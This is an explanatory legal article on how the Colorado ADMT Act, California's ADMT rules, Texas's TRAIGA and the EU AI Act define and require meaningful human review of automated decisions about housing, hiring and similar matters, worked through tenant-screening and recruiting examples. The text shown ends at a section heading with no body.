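# How state laws and the EU AI Act define meaningful human review of AI decisions

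## Human review of automated decisions and the laws that require it

Human review of an automated decision means that a person checks, confirms or changes a decision that software made or helped to make. Landlords, employers, banks and public agencies use software to score and sort applicants, and several American states and the European Union have passed laws on how a person must be involved. These laws involve the reviewer at different points in the process and grant different powers, so an organisation can comply with one law and still break another.

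Suppose a tenant in Denver asks to renew her lease. Her landlord uses a screening service that combines her credit file, rent payments and any court records into one score. The score falls below the landlord's cut-off, so the property manager sends her a refusal. Her score is low mostly because it includes an eviction case against another woman with the same name. The tenant doesn't know this, but she writes back and asks for a person to reconsider her application.

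On a second look, the property manager could open the file, see the same score and confirm the refusal. A human would have reviewed the decision, but the mistake would stand. To find it, she has to pull the court record and compare dates of birth, and she will only think to do that if she knows the score draws on court records. The landlord may not know this unless the screening company explains it. The manager also needs the authority to grant the lease. Even then, she may defer to the score. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A law that only required a human somewhere in the process would do nothing to counter it.

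These laws call the screening company, which makes the system, the developer, and the landlord, who uses it on people, the deployer. The EU AI Act calls the developer the provider. A consequential decision affects a person's access to something important, such as a home, a job, credit or health care. An adverse outcome is a consequential decision that denies, ends, reduces or materially worsens what the person gets.

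The refusal the tenant received fits both terms under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which practitioners call the Colorado ADMT Act. ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology, which is software that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The Act covers residential leases. A renewal at a much higher rent could also count as an adverse outcome if similar tenants got better terms and the increase was likely to price her out.

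### Where the law can put a person

One option is to have a person decide before the outcome takes effect. The software supplies its score, and the property manager studies the file and makes the decision. California's rules on automated decision-making technology encourage this arrangement but do not require it. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the rules cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business that gives a competent person a real say in each decision falls outside them. Health insurance law is stricter. California's SB 1120, for example, allows only a licensed clinician to issue a denial based on medical necessity.

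Human review before a decision takes effect helps the tenant most, because the reviewer may notice the wrong court record while she still has a home. It is also expensive, because the deployer must pay someone to review every case, including the many that nobody would dispute. A reviewer who works through a long queue of mostly sound scores also has good reason to start trusting them.

The Colorado ADMT Act provides for human review after the decision. A landlord may let software weigh heavily in refusing a tenant, but must then, within thirty days, describe the decision and the software's role in it and explain the tenant's rights. One of those rights is to ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the landlord must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Similarly, Zweifel-Keegan notes that in California a business that uses software in place of a person must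 generally either let people opt out or let them appeal to someone with authority to overturn the result.

Review on request costs less because the deployer pays only for the cases that people contest, but people who do not ask get no review. The tenant in Denver has to read the notice, understand it and write back, and by then her lease may have run out. The Act's section on consumer rights does not require the landlord to keep the apartment empty while he reconsiders.

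The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning that people supervise the system while it runs. High-risk systems are those in a use that the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those built into a regulated product. The supervisor watches how the system behaves and can set aside an output or stop the system. She may never open a tenant's file, but she is well placed to notice that a tenant-screening service attaches the wrong court records to people with common surnames. A reviewer who hears one appeal a week could easily mistake that pattern for unrelated errors.

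A deployer can face more than one of these arrangements, even within a single state. The Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, gives people a right to opt out of profiling in decisions about housing, lending, employment and similar matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a company may refuse the opt-out if a human was involved in the processing and the company gives the consumer certain information. A Colorado landlord may therefore have to determine how much a person contributed before the decision under the privacy law, and then offer a review afterwards under the ADMT Act. The ADMT Act does not settle how the two laws interact.

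### Dates and legal status

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which is in force, gives people no general right to have a person review a private company's decision. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software, does not require human review either, but a person's role in the decision affects whether the law covers the tool. The table summarizes each law as of December 2026.

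| Law | Where a person comes in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA (Texas) | No general review duty for private companies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | On appeal, after an adverse decision | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Colorado ADMT Act (SB 26-189) | On request, after an adverse outcome | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027; a court order suspends enforcement |
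| California ADMT rules | Before the decision, or on appeal after it | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | While the system is in use | Apply from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No reviewer required | City has enforced it since July 2023 |
| California SB 1120 (health insurance) | Before a denial | In force since 1 January 2025 |

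Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products.

In 2024 Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute, the Colorado AI Act, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked for amendments. Legislators delayed its start in a special session in August 2025, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed the ADMT Act to replace it. The new statute drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It mainly keeps those for notice, record-keeping, correction of wrong data and human review, so review makes up a larger share of the law than before.

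The ADMT Act also requires Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, when the duties begin. According to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October. An interim draft followed on 6 October.

Business groups complained about the timetable at the hearing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the obligations start no sooner than twelve months after the final rules are published. Weiser's office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that such a statement is not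 binding and does not define its terms. The objection is fair, because a deployer cannot plan a staffing budget around enforcement priorities that may change. Among consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules.

### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to stop the Colorado AI Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the law's algorithmic discrimination provisions would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's preferred viewpoints. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the department also argued that the law's disclosure duties were compelled speech and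 that its discrimination provisions imposed unlawful race- and sex-conscious obligations.

Three days later the court suspended enforcement, with the agreement of xAI and the attorney general. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) forbids Weiser to begin an investigation or enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any law replacing the Colorado AI Act that the legislature enacted in the same session, which includes the ADMT Act.

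Lawyers disagree about when xAI must request the injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June 2026, four weeks after Polis signed the new statute. McDermott and Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) count the 28 days from the adoption of final rules. The order's wording supports this second reading, since the period starts on "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old law or its replacement. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI has until 29 January to file. The 14 days start once the court has heard the motion and ruled. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October, and no ruling on an injunction has come to light since.

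The order does not postpone the ADMT Act, so deployers must still comply from 1 January 2027. But only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the order's protection depends on when the conduct happened. Under the order's present terms, Weiser could not pursue a landlord, even after the ruling, for refusing a review in January. Tenants cannot sue under the Act either, so for at least some weeks a tenant would get a review only if the landlord chose to give one.

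The court's order is a weak reason to delay preparation. The court can change it, and a ruling in Colorado's favour would leave deployers only two weeks to train reviewers and obtain documentation from a developer before their conduct became open to enforcement. The order also does not cover the Colorado Privacy Act or the state's discrimination laws.

The lawsuit may also have less to challenge than it did in April, because its main target, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, is gone. The order provides for this change by allowing xAI to amend its complaint. The compelled-speech argument could apply to the notices that the ADMT Act requires. It fits the review duty less well, because a landlord who reconsiders a lease isn't being forced to express anything. But an injunction against the notices alone would severely weaken the right to review, because people who don't know about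 the right won't use it.

### Federal efforts to override state law

The Justice Department's part in the case follows from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the U.S. attorney general to challenge state AI laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order also led to the AI Litigation Task Force, a unit set up to bring these challenges. Colorado's AI law was the first state AI law that the federal government asked a court to strike down. According to LexBlog, Colorado's effort to amend the statute began well before the order, under pressure from business and from a working group that the governor set up, though the lawsuit and the federal stance sped up the last stage of the repeal.

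An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress, or press the states by other means. It has not always kept up with changes in state law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

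How far Congress would preempt, or displace, state laws on human review depends on the wording of its bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". On a natural reading, a landlord's duty to reconsider a refusal would survive because it concerns the use of a system rather than its development. The duties that Colorado places on developers are more exposed. They include giving deployers instructions for human review, and a developer could argue that they regulate its model. If that argument succeeded, the landlord would still owe the tenant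 a review but might not be able to find out what went into the score.

A Senate draft reported in September 2026 goes further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Congress has enacted neither draft. If the final wording overrode state laws on AI in general, and not just those on model development, Colorado's review right would probably be overridden too. The effect on California's rules is less clear because they belong to a general privacy law, and a court would first have to decide whether they count as AI law.

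## Finding out whether a law requires human review

Congress has not overridden state laws on AI decisions, so an organisation that uses software to make decisions about people still has to check whether each state law requires human review. It needs to do this before it trains a reviewer, and the answer is easy to get wrong in Texas.

### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA, 2025) contains no general duty of human review and no definition of it, although the act often appears on lists of AI oversight laws. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), which summarises the bill section by section, describes neither. If the tenant with the wrong eviction record lived in Dallas, this statute would not entitle her to human review.

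Most of TRAIGA's bans depend on what the developer or deployer intended. A company may not deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or for the sole purpose of infringing constitutional rights. It also may not use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully on grounds such as race, sex or age. A worse result for one group, known as a disparate impact, does not by itself prove that intent. These bans give a company little reason to appoint a human reviewer. They may even discourage it, because a company that never checks its hiring tool for bias can more easily deny that it meant to discriminate.

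Government agencies must tell members of the public when they are interacting with an agency's AI system, even where this would be obvious. This duty fits a chatbot on a benefits website much better than a program that scores benefit applications in the background, because only the chatbot interacts with anyone. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

TRAIGA's closest provision to an oversight requirement is in its enforcement chapter. When someone complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. He can use it to ask a deployer for a high-level description of its monitoring and safeguards, including its "oversight, use, and learning process". A company without such a process would have to say so. But TRAIGA sets no standard for the process and no penalty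 for lacking one, so a short written account of who monitors the system and how they handle problems is sensible preparation.

TRAIGA also has a defence that some companies may read too broadly. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The statute names the generative AI profile of the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and accepts other national or international frameworks. Following a framework without finding the violation is not enough. The company can instead rely on having discovered the violation through testing or feedback from others. The defence therefore rewards human checking of the system as a whole, but not of any one person's case.

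If the attorney general finds the violation first, the company has 60 days to fix it before he can sue. After that, penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it does not. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made the company tell the person who complained that it had dealt with the problem, where technically feasible. The legislature dropped that requirement. Texas cities cannot impose it themselves, because TRAIGA overrides local regulation of AI.

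Some of the confusion about Texas may come from HB 1709, an earlier, failed bill from the same sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione. It was much closer to the Colorado AI Act and would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The category excluded tools that detect patterns in past decisions, provided they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without sufficient human review". So even in HB 1709, that phrase gave deployers a way to stay out of the high-risk category without giving anyone a right to a reviewer.

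Public bodies in Texas must also follow SB 1964, another 2025 statute. It directs the state's Department of Information Resources to write an AI code of ethics, which must cover human oversight among other subjects, and state agencies and local governments must adopt it. This only requires them to adopt guidance, so a person who loses a benefit would still need the agency's ordinary appeal process to get the decision reconsidered.

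### Tools and organisations outside the Colorado Act

Colorado's ADMT Act creates a right to human review, but a deployer first has to determine whether the Act covers the tool, the decision and the organisation.

The Colorado General Assembly excluded sixteen kinds of technology from the definition of ADMT. Most are utilities such as calculators, databases, firewalls and spell-checkers. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning. The Act also excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. Software that condenses each job application to one page would probably be excluded. If it also gives each applicant a match score, it does more than present information, so the exclusion is unlikely to apply.

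The Act excludes a general-purpose chatbot if its terms of use prohibit using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions. If a recruiter pastes applications into a chatbot and asks whom to interview, her employer probably loses the exclusion even if the terms prohibit this use, because she intends to use the answer in hiring.

The decision must also concern one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. Routine scheduling, customer service triage and workflow management are not covered unless they materially influence a decision in one of these areas. For example, the law would cover scheduling software that offers interview slots only to high-scoring applicants.

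The exclusion for fraud prevention has no such condition, and it may be broad. A bank that closes an account because of a fraud alert can argue that the closure was an activity relating to fraud prevention, so the customer has no right to have a person reconsider it.

The Act also exempts some organisations. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms count as complying with the Act. Most health care providers and health plans are exempt if they fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, although a hospital that uses ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance must tell patients how to request human review where that applies. Neither exemption covers employment, so a hospital that screens nurses with software must follow the same rules as any other employer. The Act also exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. Schools and colleges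 under the federal student privacy law may use their existing appeal procedures instead of creating new ones.

Lenders get a narrower concession that covers only notices. A lender that already sends a denial notice under federal credit law does not need to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one contains the required information, but the borrower still has the right to request a review. The Act has no exemption for small organisations, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also applies to nonprofits.

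### When software materially influences a decision

The last question is how much the output influenced the decision. Under the Act, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning one large enough to matter, and also affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the choice. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

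The requirement that the score affect the outcome can by itself rule out a right to review. Suppose the property manager in Denver refuses an applicant for having no income, then opens the applicant's screening score, which is also low. The score did not contribute to the refusal, so the applicant should have no right to a review under this Act.

Colorado's definition does not mention whether a human made the final decision. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, contrasts this with California's rules, which depend on the human's role. In Colorado, a score may have materially influenced a refusal even if a manager read the score, thought it over and signed the refusal herself.

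The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify the term. In August 2026 his department, the Colorado Department of Law, published two versions for comment in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, which may be the case when other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

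The difference matters for ordinary decisions that combine a score with other factors. Suppose a landlord weighs income, references and a screening score, with the score counting for a fifth of the decision. Standard 1 would cover the score because a fifth is not trivial, but Standard 2 might not, because income and references together count for four times as much.

Both versions start from the same presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the deployer. The department would presume material influence if the output ranks, scores, recommends, sets a threshold or limits the options. For the presumption to apply, the output must also concern the person affected and be consistent with the outcome, and either the decision-maker must have reviewed it or someone must have used it to screen what she saw.

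A deployer can rebut the presumption, but the two versions ask for different evidence:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is de minimis if | Its impact is trivial | It is not a substantial factor |
| Evidence that helps the deployer | The decision-maker recorded her own judgment before the output was available, never viewed it, or decided against it; or a documented cut-off settled the matter | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, which was consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide |

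Standard 1 mainly concerns whether the output could have swayed the decision-maker. Someone who wrote down her view before the score arrived can show that it did not. Standard 2 concerns the quality of the person's own work and allows her to see the score while she does it. This is harder to verify afterwards. A manager who saw a low score and then read the references may honestly believe that the references persuaded her, but neither she nor an investigator can easily tell whether the score made her read them more harshly.

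According to Crenshaw, the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported. He says the draft also borrows from Standard 1, because it accepts hard cut-offs that the deployer applies consistently, along with other evidence from the time of the decision. No final rules had appeared by early December 2026, so Standard 2 is the likely test but not yet the law.

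Standard 2 also fits the statute's wording awkwardly. A factor can be more than trivial but less than substantial, and "non-de minimis" more naturally means "more than trivial." A court that read the words literally could prefer something like Standard 1. The department could respond that the Act expressly allows it to write presumptions and indicators for this term. But a deployer whose tool is outside the Act only under Standard 2 is relying on a rule that could change.

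### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Some laws apply only when no human takes part in the decision. This rule is attractive because it exempts employers who use software as one aid among several, but it also gives other employers an inexpensive way to avoid the law. A company can have an employee click "approve" on each output and then claim that a person decided. If the regulator accepts this, the company no longer owes the notices, opt-outs or appeals that the law requires for automated decisions, and applicants get the same outcomes as before.

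Lawmakers usually respond to this problem by defining what the reviewer must do. California, for example, requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A click alone doesn't meet this definition, but the definition is less effective in practice because the company is the first to judge whether it has met it. If the company concludes that its reviewer qualifies, it sends no notice about automated decisions. Applicants who don't know that software was involved have no reason to complain, so regulators may be least likely to hear about the weakest reviewers.

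Colorado's trigger reduces the incentive because adding a person does not, by itself, take a decision outside the Act. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, include several examples. In one, software recommends against promoting a software developer, and two human reviewers look at the recommendation. The employer must still send her an adverse outcome notice, which must explain her right to a further review. In another, a human verifies a scholarship award that software calculated, and the student must still receive a notice.

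The drawback is that the Act also covers employers who review applications properly. A trained recruiter may study an application for half an hour, reject it for good reasons and find that the software's output also favoured rejection. Because the output is consistent with the outcome, the presumption applies and the employer has to rebut it. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a reviewer agrees with. Crenshaw objects to the presumption in the interim draft on much the same grounds. He argues that it confuses correlation with causation, penalises accurate tools and gives companies less reason to pay for human review.

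Crenshaw is right that an accurate tool and a competent reviewer will agree most of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the tool influenced the reviewer. But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer is the one who has it. An applicant cannot know whether the recruiter opened her file. Crenshaw's proposal to replace the "consistent with the outcome" condition with factors such as the reviewer's authority and knowledge would also bring Colorado closer to California's approach and the incentive it creates.

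Other business groups want to go further. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the Act where a human retains full decision authority, even if the person refers to the output. Under that rule, an employer could satisfy the law with a job description that gives recruiters the authority to reject a tool's suggestions. Almost every recruiter already has that authority, but it doesn't help applicants if she never uses it. Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

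Standard 2 restores part of the incentive. An employer that can show independent review by a knowledgeable person with authority may avoid the whole Act, including its notice requirements. The employer has to overcome a presumption to show this, which is a real obstacle, but much of the evidence would be paperwork it designs itself, and a form with a box for "I independently reviewed the application" is easy to produce. Standard 1 is harder to satisfy with a form alone, provided the system records when the reviewer entered her judgment and when she first saw the output.

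### One hiring tool under four laws

Suppose a company has 87 applicants for a job. Its software reads the applications and picks ten people to interview. A recruiter looks at the ten profiles, finds nothing wrong and approves the list. She could open the other 77 applications but does not. The company then rejects those 77 people.

In Texas, the company owes rejected applicants no review and, as a private employer, no notice under TRAIGA, whatever part the recruiter played in the decision. It breaks the statute only if it used the tool with the intent to discriminate. A rejected applicant may not be able to use the attorney general's complaint form, because the form is for consumers and TRAIGA's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

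In Colorado the tool is covered, because hiring is one of the seven areas and the software goes beyond organising applications to sort people into those who go forward and those who do not. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) likewise advises employers to expect coverage for any tool that ranks or scores people. The facts also fit the presumption closely, since the tool limited the recruiter's options, screened what she looked at and produced output that matched the final result for all 77 applicants. She cannot rebut the presumption under either standard because she formed no view of those applicants. Each of the 77 is entitled to a notice and may then request a review.

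The department's August draft repeats this example with the same numbers but no recruiter. In that version, the software uses a consumer report, such as a background check from an outside agency, so federal law already requires the employer to notify the 77 applicants. The employer may use that notice for Colorado too if it adds the information about the software and the applicants' rights. The draft does not settle whether a staffing agency or the employer should owe the deployer's duties when the agency runs the software and the employer relies on its list, and the department asked for comments on that question.

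California's rules apply only if the company is large enough or handles enough personal data. One threshold is revenue above roughly $28 million. If the rules apply, the recruiter's approval probably does not count as human involvement, because she analysed nothing about the 77 people she turned down, and the tool would therefore be automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The 77 may still get no appeal. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for a tool that a business uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. A company that relies on the exception would need evidence that its software predicts performance.

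The EU AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, so the company will have to arrange human oversight whether or not the recruiter approves the software's decisions. Her role matters more under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

Now suppose the recruiter reads all 87 applications herself, with the software's list beside her, and then approves the same ten names.

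| Law | Recruiter approves the list | Recruiter reads all 87 applications |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | No review duty | No review duty |
| Colorado ADMT Act, Standard 1 | Covered | Probably covered, unless she recorded her judgment before seeing the list or has other evidence of independence |
| Colorado ADMT Act, Standard 2 | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California ADMT rules | Covered, but the hiring exception may remove the appeal | Not covered, if she understands the output and can change the decision |
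| EU AI Act | Oversight required | Oversight required |

The extra work changes the answer in California and, if the interim draft survives, in Colorado. At ten minutes an application, reading all 87 takes fourteen and a half hours. If the recruiter only approves the list and eight of the 77 later ask for a review, those reviews take an hour and twenty minutes, though the employer must also send the notices. An employer that wants to save time would therefore rather remain covered by the Colorado Act and review applications on request than read every application to avoid coverage. Avoiding coverage takes less time only if the employer falsely claims to have read them all.

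## Carrying out the review that Colorado requires

An employer that rejects 77 applicants with the help of a covered tool must be ready to have a person reconsider any of those rejections. Colorado first created this kind of right in the Colorado AI Act of 2024, now repealed. People could appeal an adverse decision, and the appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible. A deployer could refuse an appeal only if it was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger her life or safety. The act did not define human review, so a manager who glanced at a low score and confirmed it could have claimed to comply.

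The governor's working group published a proposed replacement in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the proposal would have required the deployer's notice to tell people how to request "a meaningful human review or reconsideration". Mondaq's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* gives the example of an apartment complex that rejects an applicant after AI screening. The complex would have had much the same duties to notify the applicant as it has under the final statute.

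The word "or" was a weakness, because a deployer might have rerun its software and called that reconsideration. Mondaq's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law* describes a proposal with a larger gap, which required the notice to cover human review only "if available". A deployer that offered no human review would have had nothing to explain. The statute that passed in May requires an opportunity for both review and reconsideration, limited only by what is commercially reasonable.

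### The statutory definition

Colorado defines meaningful human review in section 6-1-1701(15). The deployer designates a person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it.

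The property manager in Denver needs authority over the decision, so she must be able to renew the lease despite the screening company's score. She does not need the power to change the score. The word "modify" matters when the adverse outcome is a price or a condition. If software sets a tenant's security deposit at $2,500 and the manager can only confirm that amount or waive the deposit entirely, she lacks part of the authority that the definition requires.

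The statute does not define primary evidence. The term most naturally means the material the score is based on, such as the court file, the rent ledger or a reference from the previous landlord. A reviewer who reads only the score and a list of reasons for it has probably not considered any primary evidence. The meaning of "available" is less clear. The landlord in Denver may have nothing in his files except the score, and he could argue that no primary evidence was available to him. But court records are generally public, and the mistake about the tenant is visible only there. If the reviewer never had to look beyond the landlord's own files, the review would miss mistakes like this one, which it could otherwise correct.

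The ban on defaulting to the output targets automation bias. It has to mean that the reviewer reaches her own view, not that she must disagree, since many scores are right. This is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because a reviewer who thought carefully may record the same decision as one who simply deferred.

The landlord depends on the developer to meet the requirement for enough information. The statute requires developers to give deployers a list of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review. It also protects trade secrets, including source code and model weights. Developers can usually provide the required information without revealing those secrets. For example, the screening company can explain that its score draws on eviction cases and matches them by name without showing anyone its code.

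The conflict arises when a developer treats the principal factors themselves as secret. The definition makes no exception for a reviewer whose supplier won't explain the output, so the landlord's review could fail to meet it because of the developer's refusal. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a developer that withholds information must cite its legal authority and find a way to meet the statute's requirements without revealing the secret. A landlord would be wise to ask for this explanation before signing the contract, because he may have little time to negotiate once a review is due.

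### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The definition does not say how long a review may take, who may conduct it or how much training is enough, which leaves much to the attorney general's rules. The August draft covered these matters in Rule 7.7, and the interim draft of 6 October moved them to Rule 8.7, which Crenshaw still considered more prescriptive than the statute. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November.

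Adoption also probably starts the 28-day period in which xAI can request an injunction in its lawsuit. If the court counts from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December 2026.

Some of the October changes help people who want to contest a decision. As Crenshaw describes the interim draft, a deployer that does not hold the relevant data has fifteen days to give the person a list of every third party that does. The list must show which categories of data each one holds and how the person can exercise her rights there. The August draft did not require this list. It required the landlord to correct a mistake in his own systems, but the wrong eviction record would stay in the screening company's database, where the next landlord would find it. With the list, the tenant can find out who holds the record and contest it there.

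The interim draft also confirms that, under the statute, people can demand correction of facts but not of opinions, predictions or scores. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the score therefore has to ask for human review.

A deployer that built its procedure around the August draft should check each step against the adopted text. The draft is still a useful guide to what the department intends, because it describes a review from the request to the reply and includes worked examples.

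### From the request to the reply

Under the August draft, the notice of an adverse outcome must link to the page where the person can exercise her rights. She must be able to send a request at any hour and without opening a new account. The form must let her explain why she wants a review, identify the information she disputes and supply evidence. The landlord must take reasonable steps to confirm her identity but cannot charge her for this.

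The landlord then has 10 days to acknowledge the request and 45 days from receiving it to finish the review and reply. If he took the full 30 days to send the notice, 75 days could pass between the refusal and the result, plus the time the tenant took to write back. The draft addresses this delay by requiring the deployer to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". This may be the most valuable part of the rule for a tenant, since she keeps her home in the meantime. But the draft does not explain when suspension is possible. A landlord who has already signed a lease with someone else will claim that it is not, so a tenant who writes back quickly is better protected than one who waits.

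The tenant in Denver may not need a human review. She can ask the landlord to correct her data, and if he got the eviction record from someone else and has no documents to support it, her statement that it is wrong is enough. She can then have the decision made again with the correct data. The draft does not require a person to make the new decision, so the software could make it. This is a quick remedy for a plain factual mistake, but it does not help a tenant whose data is accurate and whose score still makes no sense.

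#### Choosing the type of review

A reviewer begins by reading the request and deciding what kind of review could change the outcome. Under the draft, a review that could not change the outcome is not meaningful, no matter how carefully the reviewer works.

If the request suggests that the software malfunctioned, for example through a glitch, a transcription error or a wrong setting, the review may consist of correcting the software and running the decision again. If the software was unsuitable, the reviewer would probably have to examine the person's own evidence. The draft treats software as unsuitable if it considered the wrong factors, lacked important information or was never intended for this type of decision, or if the person's circumstances were unusual.

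Deciding first whether the software malfunctioned or lacked a fact saves effort, because nobody has to test software that could not have had the missing fact. But the reviewer then has to make the most difficult judgment when she knows least. A tenant who writes "this score must be wrong" gives her very little information. If she assumes a glitch, tests the software and finds none, she may never open the file that would have changed her mind.

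#### Who may conduct it

The reviewer must, "whenever feasible", be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. A property manager's assistant therefore should not review the manager's refusal. A landlord who runs one building alone has nobody else to ask, so the words "whenever feasible" allow him to review his own decision.

The reviewer also needs knowledge of the subject that matches the seriousness of the outcome. Her training has to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information that the software uses, and enough of the subject to recognise when further evidence would be valuable. This last requirement narrows the gap that the word "available" leaves in the statute, because a reviewer trained to notice that a court file would settle the matter will find it hard to justify not looking for one.

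The statute gives the reviewer authority to overturn the decision. To help her use it, the draft bars upper management from steering her towards a result and requires the company to protect her from retaliation. A phone call from a director who wants the refusal confirmed would clearly count as steering. A standing policy that nobody below a certain score gets a lease would have the same effect on the tenant, but the draft does not settle whether such a policy counts as steering.

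#### The ban on software assistance

The draft also prohibits using ADMT to assist in the review, so the reviewer may not ask a chatbot whether the tenant's explanation is convincing. She can still search a database or use a calculator, because the statute does not count those as ADMT. A tool that only summarises documents might also be excluded, but relying on it would be risky because the summary could omit the date of birth she needs to see.

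This ban is hard to reconcile with the type of review in which the deployer repairs the software and runs the decision again. One possible reading is that the person's finding that the software failed is the review, and the new run is a fresh decision that follows it. The draft doesn't explain how the two fit together. It also doesn't set a separate standard for the statute's requirement that the reviewer not default to the output, although the ban at least prevents the reviewer from replacing one machine's output with another's.

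#### The reply

The deployer's reply must give the decision, the type of review, the factors the reviewer considered and her reasons. Those reasons must be specific to the evidence. A general description of how the software works, such as "Our screening model considers rental history", is not enough, but "The eviction case names a woman born in a different year, so we have disregarded it" would pass. The deployer must also keep a record of the review.

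### When a review is commercially reasonable

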